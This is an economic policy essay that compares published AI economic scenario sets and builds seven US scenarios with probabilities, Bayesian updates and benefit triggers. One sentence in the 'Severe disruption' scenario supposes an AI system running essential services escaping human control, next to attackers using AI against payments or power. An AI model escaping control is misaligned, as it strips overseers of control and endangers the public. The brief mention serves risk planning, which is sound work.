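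Barr and Warsh disagree about which future is worst for workers. Warsh expects "a more notable rise in unemployment" if AI disappoints than if it displaces people, whereas Barr expects mass joblessness in the boom. A labour ministry that had read only Warsh would prepare for a recession, with temporary benefits until people returned to their old jobs, while one that had read only Barr would prepare for permanent job losses. The speeches don't settle the disagreement because neither includes the numbers behind its claims. Neither even estimates the size of the bust, though the IMF estimated that its own version would cut world growth by up to 1.3 percentage points in a single year.

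Warsh left out inflation. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for rising prices, and that many had just signalled support for higher interest rates. Barr covered inflation in February, warning that data centres competing for scarce electricity could push prices up. Rugaber also notes that Warsh spent more time on AI's downsides than he had in earlier speeches.

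Neither Barr nor Warsh included a catastrophe scenario, though Barr mentioned "apocalyptic" predictions and cited the Dallas Fed's chart, and Warsh worried about attacks on infrastructure. According to Pringle, Warsh said the outcomes left out of his three scenarios probably include the "one that will prove most accurate", so treating the three as the full range of possibilities goes against his advice.

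The Federal Reserve doesn't sell AI, but all three leaders of its task force on productivity and jobs have ties to the industry. One of them, Charles Jones, is also an author of Anthropic's scenarios, so agreement between the two institutions doesn't amount to two independent opinions. He also wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, which makes lack of expertise a less likely explanation for the missing catastrophe in Anthropic's set. Another leader, Marc Andreessen, warned at the November conference that regulation could limit AI's economic benefits (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). But the Board's own staff built Warsh's scenarios, and two of the three include higher unemployment, so there's no sign that the industry wrote them.

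### Oxford Economics' four pathways

Oxford Economics summarises its set in *The economic impact of AI: four future pathways*. In its central case, AI spreads steadily, raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over ten years and causes no lasting rise in unemployment. The other three are:

- **Breakthrough.** Firms adopt AI quickly, and workers move easily into new jobs.
- **Disruption.** Productivity rises about as much, but workers can't move so easily, and some unemployment becomes permanent.
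- **Disappointment.** Adoption and productivity fall short of what financial markets already expect.

Breakthrough and Disruption are the best-designed pair of scenarios in any of these sets. Their productivity gains are similar but their results for workers differ, so readers can't assume that higher productivity will be good for jobs.

By 2060, GDP in the G7 countries could be 8 percent higher in Oxford Economics' Breakthrough scenario and 4 percent lower in its Disappointment scenario. Oxford Economics doesn't state in its public summary what it measures these changes against. If the comparison is with an economy without AI, Disappointment is a real loss, and something must have done lasting damage.

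If the Disappointment scenario is measured against the central case, it mostly means that the expected gain doesn't happen. Suppose the central case leaves G7 output 3.5 percent above the no-AI baseline, and the gain stops there. Output 4 percent below the central case is then 1.035 × 0.96 = 0.994 of the baseline, a loss of only 0.6 percent. If the central gain kept growing after the first decade, Disappointment would end up above the baseline, and every scenario in the set could be optimistic about output. The name and description suggest a comparison with the central case, but a ministry should confirm this before using the figure.

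Either way, the range is narrow. Spread over the 34 years from 2026, the 8 percent gain adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, and the 4 percent loss subtracts about an eighth. Anthropic's substantial scenario reaches a slightly larger gain than Breakthrough, thirty years earlier. Oxford Economics says its pathways put "bounds" around the question, which is a reason to hold them to the stricter standard for scenario sets. A large boom and a severe crisis would both fall outside those bounds.

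The set does better on differences between countries. Oxford Economics expects the G7 to gain most, and countries with weaker digital connections, such as India, to gain considerably less. The company sells forecasts and scenarios rather than AI, so it can profit as easily from worried clients as from hopeful ones.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The survey by Karger and colleagues comes closest to assigning probabilities to these scenarios. They recruited five groups: academic economists, employees of leading AI companies, policy researchers at US think tanks and research institutions, superforecasters and the general public. The economists included people who publish on AI, speakers at major conferences on the subject, faculty from the top 100 departments and a separate sample of prominent economists.

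Each person forecast growth, productivity, labour force participation and inequality for 2030 and 2050. They did this once for the future as they expected it, and again for each of three levels of AI progress by 2030:

- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
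- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

The levels describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would adopt it. The slow case already looks dated for software, where agents now often finish work that would take a person a day.

On average, the economists gave slow AI progress about a 39 percent chance, moderate progress about 47 percent, and rapid progress 14 percent. If progress is rapid, their median forecasts for 2050 are growth of 3.5 percent a year, 55 percent of adults in the labour force, and the richest tenth holding 80 percent of wealth. Karger and colleagues point out that each has a precedent. The US economy grew at such rates after the Second World War, participation was that low before most women took paid jobs, and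 wealth was that concentrated before the war.

Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 percent in 2030, from AI that can't do physical work. These economists expect less than a quarter of that, even in 2050 and even with capable robots. To explain the forecasts they made without any condition on AI, they cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the long record of ordinary growth. Some of those would also hold back an economy with very capable AI, and the model behind the extreme scenario has no ageing population and lets firms add capital very fast. Still, economists who rely on past growth could be as wrong about this as forecasters were about AI's mathematical ability.

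The survey also allows for bad outcomes, because respondents gave ranges. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2 percent a year over 2025–2029, even with rapid progress. That threshold amounts to about one ordinary recession, since four years of 2 percent growth and one year in which output shrinks by 2 percent average 1.2 percent. Anything worse falls within that one-in-ten chance, and the survey doesn't describe what it would look like.

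No question separately covers a collapse in spending, an investment bust or a catastrophe. Respondents could allow for these in their numbers, and some named war or existential risk in their comments, but a planner can't tell how much these possibilities affected the numbers. The survey does cover policy, which Anthropic leaves out. Respondents estimated how six proposals would affect growth and participation. Among the economists, 72 percent supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37 percent a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee.

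Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported the research with a grant. It also funds work on AI safety, so it has views on AI but no commercial interest in it. Some respondents work for AI companies and do have one. Their forecasts had little effect on the overall results, since opinions differed more within each group of respondents than between groups.

### How the sets compare

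Only Anthropic's set is clearly one-sided on output, and its authors disclose why. Under their main assumption about capital, it is also one-sided on the average wage. They report the runs in which that wage falls, but the public page shows only the rise. Barr's set has no case in which output is explicitly below the baseline, although a bust could take it there. Whether Oxford Economics' set has such a case depends on what the 4 percent is measured against. Warsh's set includes a slowdown. The survey's medians are above the official growth forecasts, but its ranges extend below them.

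The sets also all omit a recession caused by AI that works well, in which workers lose income faster than anyone replaces their spending, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. Where a scenario does describe a slump, it happens because AI disappoints. The survey allows for weak growth alongside very capable AI but doesn't specify how that would happen. None of the sets includes a catastrophe scenario.

In the table, "disclosed" means that the authors name the omission themselves.

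| Set | Output | Jobs | Distribution | Demand | Investment bust | Severe outcomes | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues (Anthropic) | Above baseline in all three | Unemployment of 3.9% to 11.9% | Labour share and two groups of workers | Omitted, disclosed | Omitted, disclosed | Omitted, disclosed | None, disclosed |
| Barr | Strong gain, boom, or small gain that fades | Mass joblessness in one | Gains go to a few in one | Omitted | Included, no figures | Omitted | None, but favours gradual adoption |
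| Warsh | Strong growth in two, slowdown in one | Unemployment rises in two | Shared gains in one | No separate scenario | Included, no figures | Attacks named, no scenario | None |
| Oxford Economics | +8% to −4% by 2060, comparison not stated | Lasting unemployment in one | Differences between countries | No separate scenario | AI falls short of market expectations | Omitted | None in the summary |
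| Karger and colleagues | Medians above official forecasts, ranges below | 55% participation by 2050 if progress is rapid | Richest tenth hold 80% of wealth by 2050 if progress is rapid | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Left to respondents | Slow 39%, moderate 47%, rapid 14% |

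## Assemble a complete set of scenarios

A finance ministry that wants to plan for a catastrophe, or for a recession caused by AI that works well, has to assemble its own set of scenarios.

### What "complete" can mean

No set covers every future. But a set can be complete for a particular decision if it includes every future that would change the decision and for which someone can explain the cause. That gives four requirements:

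- a scenario for each important way in which outcomes could differ
- the same outcome measures in every scenario, including the worst year as well as the last
- at least one loss on every outcome for which researchers have described how a loss could happen
- a stated probability that the future will fit none of the scenarios

The ministry can check the set of scenarios by showing it to outsiders and asking them to name a missing one that would wreck its budget. If someone names one with a plausible cause, the ministry should add it or list it as an omission.

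### Four questions that generate the set

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) shows how scenarios can differ in more than growth. Its four scenarios vary how much AI raises productivity, how many people lose their jobs, and who receives the extra income. In two of them, productivity grows at the same rate and nobody loses work, but the gains go to everyone in one and only to the richest fifth in the other.

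They also list what they left out, such as a future in which AI has little effect and one in which it helps lower-paid workers most. But all four of their scenarios have faster growth than official projections, because they don't ask whether the financial system and public institutions will hold up. Adding that gives four questions:

1. Does AI stall near its present level, keep improving, or become able to do nearly all work?
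2. Do firms adopt it slowly or quickly?
3. Do most people share the gains, or only a few?
4. Do finance, infrastructure and government keep working?

Three answers to the capability question and two to each of the others give 24 combinations. Many of them lead to the same decisions. If firms barely use AI, for example, it hardly matters who receives the small gain. Merging such cases leaves about seven scenarios.

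| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Who gains | Finance and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little visible effect | Stalls or improves | Slow | Few gains to share | Hold |
| Broad gains | Improves | Quick | Most people | Hold |
| Mass displacement | Improves | Quick | Owners and less exposed workers | Hold, but respond late |
| Investment bust | Improves | Slower than investors expected | Hardly anyone for years | Finance fails |
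| Gains held by a few | Improves | Quick | A few firms | Politics turns against AI |
| Severe disruption | Any level | Quick in essential systems | Nobody | Infrastructure or control fails |
| Explosive growth | Nearly all work | Quick | Mostly owners | Hold |

### Seven futures for the United States

**Little visible effect.** Firms use AI for a small part of their work, and staff spend much of the time it saves on checking its output. Public resistance slows adoption further. Governments and investors who have already spent the expected gain lose out, so the likely response is budget cuts. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did about 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026. If the figure is still below 4 percent in late 2029, this scenario becomes more likely.

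**Broad gains.** Competition makes AI cheap, and firms use it to sell more instead of cutting staff. Prices fall, and most displaced workers find similar pay within a year. Some specialists still lose their trade. Retirees fall behind workers because Social Security payments rise with prices, not wages.

Congress would be tempted to spend the extra revenue from faster growth. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year, federal debt after thirty years would be 39 percentage points of GDP lower than officially projected. But 30 of those 39 points depend on federal spending, apart from interest, growing more slowly than the economy. In the past, Congress has mostly let spending outside the biggest benefit programmes keep pace with GDP.

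The early sign of broad gains is pay rising about as fast as output per hour. That wasn't happening in late 2026. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly wages had risen 3 percent in a year and prices 3.7 percent.

**Mass displacement.** AI agents become reliable enough to do whole office jobs, and firms stop hiring, then lay people off. The laid-off workers compete for other jobs and drive down pay there. Business owners save much of the income that workers would have spent, and the Federal Reserve replaces only part of the lost demand. Output drops below the no-AI baseline for a year or two, then recovers. Office workers and new graduates lose most. Congress extends unemployment benefits and later looks for new taxes. The sign of this scenario is a falling share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs while GDP grows.

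In an **investment bust**, AI companies' revenue grows too slowly to cover their debts, and lenders stop refinancing them. Orders for chips collapse, share prices fall and households spend less. Some lenders fail, which cuts off credit to unrelated businesses. Shareholders, builders and equipment suppliers lose first. The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, and the government rescues some lenders. An early sign would be that data-centre companies must pay much more to borrow than other firms with the same credit rating.

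In one scenario, AI share prices crash, but people keep using AI and the productivity gains arrive in the 2030s. Britain's railways similarly succeeded as a technology even though their shareholders lost most of their money. A choice between boom and bust misses this case. Schroders' *AI economic scenarios*, for example, sets a boom in which AI is "the real deal" against a bust in which a share-price bubble bursts.

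**Gains held by a few.** One or two companies pull far ahead and charge high prices, which use up what their customers save by using AI. Workers and small firms see little benefit, and voters turn against the industry. Countries without their own AI companies restrict American services. Washington might respond with something like the plan that Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes, in which the government would take half the shares of any company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue and pay Americans a dividend from them. Fear of such measures delays investment. A warning sign is that the price of a given level of AI performance stops falling.

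**Severe disruption.** Attackers use AI to disable payments or electricity, or an AI system that runs essential services fails or escapes human control. Firms can't pay wages, defaults spread, and damaged equipment takes months to replace. Nearly everyone loses, people without savings first. The government makes emergency payments and orders firms to switch off AI systems, including useful ones. The warning signs are near misses, especially outages that hit more organisations at once or take longer to repair than earlier ones. Human extinction would also belong here, but economic figures for it would be meaningless, so a publisher should state its probability separately.

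**Explosive growth.** AI takes over most research, including work on better AI, and robots build the factories and power stations it needs. For GDP to reach twice its no-AI level by 2035, growth would have to average about 16 percent a year from 2031. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* discusses a proposal called Plan A, which has even faster growth, at 50 percent in 2032, and reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts this. People who live on wages could gain nothing, so the government would need to tax capital and share out the proceeds. Spending on chips, power and robots rising above 10 percent of GDP would be an early sign. Data centres alone now account for 2.5 percent.

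The table shows illustrative outcomes, with GDP, labour income and tax revenue given as changes from a no-AI baseline. In that baseline, the economy grows 1.7 percent a year, which is CBO's projected growth rate minus the AI gain already included in it. The labour share starts at 60 percent, and the tax rates are those in the earlier tax example.

| Scenario | GDP, worst year | GDP, 2035 | Labour share, 2035 | Labour income, 2035 | Tax revenue, 2035 | Highest unemployment |
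|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little visible effect | 0 | +1% | 60% | +1% | +1% | 5% |
| Broad gains | 0 | +10% | 59% | +8% | +9% | 5% |
| Mass displacement | −3% | +10% | 50% | −8% | +3% | 11% |
| Investment bust | −4% | +2% | 60% | +2% | +2% | 8% |
| Gains held by a few | 0 | +6% | 54% | −5% | +2% | 6% |
| Severe disruption | −20% | −10% | 60% | −10% | −10% | 15% |
| Explosive growth | 0 | +100% | 30% | 0 | +63% | 12% |

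A reader who looks only at the 2035 GDP column will see six gains and one loss. The broad gains and mass displacement scenarios were deliberately given the same 2035 GDP, so they differ only in the other columns. An ordinary recession could happen in any of the seven scenarios, so the ministry should test its budget with a recession added.

### Attach rough probabilities

For the scenarios' probabilities to add up to 100 percent, every possible future must belong to exactly one scenario. Sorting futures this way requires definitions based on published figures rather than on the no-AI baseline. A reader in 2035 would start at the top of the table below and stop at the first definition that fits.

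| Scenario | It happened if, by 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disruption | GDP fell by more than 10% within a year, mainly because of AI failure or misuse | 3% |
| Explosive growth | GDP grew by more than 10% in a year, other than in a rebound | 3% |
| Investment bust | AI investment halved and a recession followed | 15% |
| Mass displacement | The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work fell by 5 points while GDP per person rose | 11% |
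| Gains held by a few | The labour share fell by 4 points and the government seized shares in AI firms or banned major uses | 8% |
| Broad gains | Output per hour grew by over 2% a year and typical pay kept up | 23% |
| Little visible effect | Output per hour grew by 1% to 2% a year | 27% |
| None of these | Anything else | 10% |

These probabilities are rough judgements, made in this order:

1. **None of these: 10 percent.** People underestimate what a list leaves out, so this share should feel slightly too high.
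2. **The two extremes: 3 percent each.** The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. If one such case in five led to explosive growth, the result would be 2.8 percent. One in five may be generous. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' combined forecasts put only a one-in-ten chance on growth above 6.4 percent a year up to 2030. The figure for severe disruption is a guess.
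3. **Investment bust: 15 percent.** The railway and telecoms booms both ended badly, which argues for a higher figure. Capital Economics' case for a slowdown without a recession argues for a lower one.
4. **The remaining 69 percent.** The economists gave slow AI progress a 39 percent chance, and 39 percent of 69 is 27, which goes to little visible effect. The other 42 points go mostly to broad gains, because earlier technologies eventually created new work for most people.

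The survey figures need careful interpretation. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a related panel of experts, pointed out that the panel's respondents had estimated how likely each scenario was to be the closest match to reality, not how likely it was to happen. A respondent who expected something unlike all the choices still had to divide 100 percent among them, which a "none of these" option would avoid.

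### Revise them on new data

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update such probabilities:

new probability = old probability × chance of the evidence in that scenario ÷ overall chance of the evidence

Suppose that by the end of 2028 output per hour has grown by at least 2.5 percent a year for two years, while the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work has fallen by a full percentage point. The ministry estimates how likely that combination would be in each scenario and multiplies the estimate by the scenario's earlier probability. For mass displacement, which had a probability of 11 percent, the estimate might be 60 percent, so the product is 11 × 0.60 = 6.6. The products for all eight rows add up to 17.95, so the probability of mass displacement rises to 6.6 ÷ 17.95, or 37 percent.

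| Scenario | Before | Chance of this evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little visible effect | 27% | 5% | 1.35 | 8% |
| Broad gains | 23% | 10% | 2.30 | 13% |
| Mass displacement | 11% | 60% | 6.60 | 37% |
| Investment bust | 15% | 10% | 1.50 | 8% |
| Gains held by a few | 8% | 30% | 2.40 | 13% |
| Severe disruption | 3% | 10% | 0.30 | 2% |
| Explosive growth | 3% | 50% | 1.50 | 8% |
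| None of these | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 11% |

If the evidence doesn't appear, that is informative too. The probability of mass displacement would then fall from 11 to about 5 percent.

Official figures change after their first release, sometimes by a lot. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of US productivity growth over the year to the third quarter from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, and the quarter's annualised rate from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. If the ministry sees a one-in-five chance that later revisions will erase its 2028 evidence, it should weight the two answers by those odds, which gives 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 5, or about 30 percent.

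Evidence helps distinguish between scenarios only if they predict different results. Labour force participation was 61.8 percent in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). If participation had moved in a straight line from its January 2025 level to the economists' 2030 forecasts, it would have been 62.0 percent that month under their main forecast and 61.4 percent under their forecast for rapid progress. The actual figure falls between the two, and low immigration and ageing also affect it, so it should hardly change the probability anyone assigns to each scenario.

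### Tie policies to thresholds

A government can prepare for a scenario without believing in it by deciding in advance what it will do if a measured figure crosses a line. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, proposes US policies for three levels of unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff |
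| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits run out, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or public ownership of AI shares |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The accounts are included in the lowest tier because they need years to grow before anyone relies on them.

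Anthropic's own economic scenarios show a weakness in using unemployment as the main trigger. In the "substantial" scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 4.6 percent below the baseline in 2030, but unemployment is only 4.6 percent, so the second tier never starts. In the "extreme" scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, between the 1982 peak of 10.8 percent and the April 2020 peak of 14.8 percent, so it isn't clear whether the third tier applies. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation, wages and the labour share, but sets no thresholds for them.

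The US government already runs a policy of this kind. Its Extended Benefits programme gives another 13 weeks of payments to people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits. The Hawaii Department of Labor explains that a state must pay these benefits when its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 120 percent of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate counts only people in the regular benefit system.

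States can add a second trigger using the ordinary unemployment rate. According to People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021), the rate must be above 6.5 percent and also 110 percent of the rate in either of the two previous years. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers using the ordinary rate reached substantially more of the people whose regular benefits had run out.

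Both triggers work better for a recession than for permanent displacement. Suppose AI raises a state's unemployment rate from 4 to 7 percent and it stays there. For the first two years, 7 percent is well above the rate in at least one of the two comparison years, so the optional trigger stays on. In the third year, both comparison years are also at 7 percent, so the trigger switches off even though unemployment has not fallen.

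The insured rate also misses graduates who never found a first job, since they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims haven't risen along with unemployment in 2026.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* offers a better design. Benefits lengthen in steps as unemployment rises. When unemployment falls, they shorten only if the share of prime-age adults with a job has risen. This second condition is useful because unemployment can fall without more people finding work. In November 2026, US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

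A trigger also needs a numerical threshold. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* proposes an "AI Dividend" that would be paid to all Americans after sustained falls in participation, squeezed wages in affected industries, or fast productivity growth without matching job growth. By late 2026, participation was falling and productivity was growing much faster than employment. Because the paper states no thresholds, nobody can say whether the payments should have begun.

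The thresholds here are examples. A ministry could write its own rules by pairing indicators, so that the same rise in unemployment leads to different responses in a boom and a bust.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work falls by 1 point in a year while GDP grows | Lengthen benefits with no end date and start wage insurance |
| The same share falls by 1 point while GDP shrinks | Lengthen benefits until the share recovers, and send households money |
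| Payroll tax receipts grow 2 points more slowly than GDP for a year | Put prepared taxes on consumption or capital to a vote |
| Data-centre companies' borrowing costs rise 3 points above those of similar firms | Check lenders' losses and postpone new spending commitments |
| Output per hour grows by 2.5% a year for three years and typical pay keeps up | Spend half of the gain held in reserve |

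Some preparations can begin without waiting for a particular scenario to unfold. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for improving unemployment insurance for everyone instead of designing help for occupations that may not need it. This is convincing as a first step because better insurance would help in mass displacement, a bust and severe disruption. But it would do little for people whose pay falls while they keep their jobs.

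Britain has done some of this work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is written for policymakers. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, departments are asked to look for actions that recur across the five scenarios. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reports that a unit set up in January 2026 monitors AI's effects on work and advises on when to introduce new policies. Unless someone has that job, a threshold can pass without anyone acting.

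### Objections to wide sets

Officials can test a budget against all seven scenarios and show ministers only the two or three in which it fails, since ministers won't remember seven. It is a mistake to cut the set before the test, because nobody yet knows which scenarios matter for that budget.

**A long list of scenarios makes unlikely futures look as likely as ordinary ones.** Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) calls mass unemployment improbable, because AI would have to bring huge productivity gains and mostly replace workers instead of helping them. That is a good reason to give the scenario a low probability and print the number beside it. In the set above, the scenarios "little visible effect" and "broad gains" have a combined probability of 50 percent, and "severe disruption" has a probability of 3 percent.

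**Bad scenarios can alarm markets**, especially when they are published without warning or probabilities, as Citrini's was. But investors know that the Federal Reserve's regular stress test isn't a forecast. A finance ministry can get investors to read its bad scenarios the same way by publishing them on a fixed date every year, alongside its favourable ones. It has better grounds for withholding certain results than for withholding the scenarios themselves. For example, naming a lender that would fail could start a run.

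The probabilities make a set this wide testable, because anyone can use them to calculate a Brier score, which measures how far they were from what happened. The score is the sum, over all rows, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the scenario occurred and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

The probabilities above would score 0.64 if the "little visible effect" scenario occurred and 1.12 if severe disruption occurred (lower scores are better). A publisher who hedged by giving all eight rows 12.5 percent would score 0.88 whatever happened. One result in 2035 is little evidence of skill, so publishers should also give probabilities for yearly figures such as productivity growth. If "none of these" happens, they should count it as a failure of the set, even though they gave it a probability.

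### A one-page disclosure list

Anyone who publishes AI scenarios could answer these points on a single page:

- **Purpose.** The decisions the set is meant to inform, the country and the period.
- **Baseline.** The path without AI, and whether official figures used for it already include AI gains.
- **Outcomes.** GDP, labour income, employment and tax revenue for every scenario, in the worst year and the last.
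- **Inputs.** What AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, what it saves, and what happens to displaced workers, with a source or the word "judgement" for each.
- **Built-in results.** Any outcome that can't fall below the baseline however the inputs change.
- **Losers.** Which groups and places lose, how much, and for how long.
- **Omissions.** Each known effect left out, and whether its largest plausible size would reverse a conclusion.
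- **Probabilities.** A figure for each scenario and for "none of these", or the reason for giving none.
- **Scoring.** The published data that will show which scenario occurred, and the date of the check.
- **Record.** The publisher's earlier forecasts and how they turned out.
- **Interests.** Who paid, what the publisher sells, and which reviewers' objections remain unanswered.
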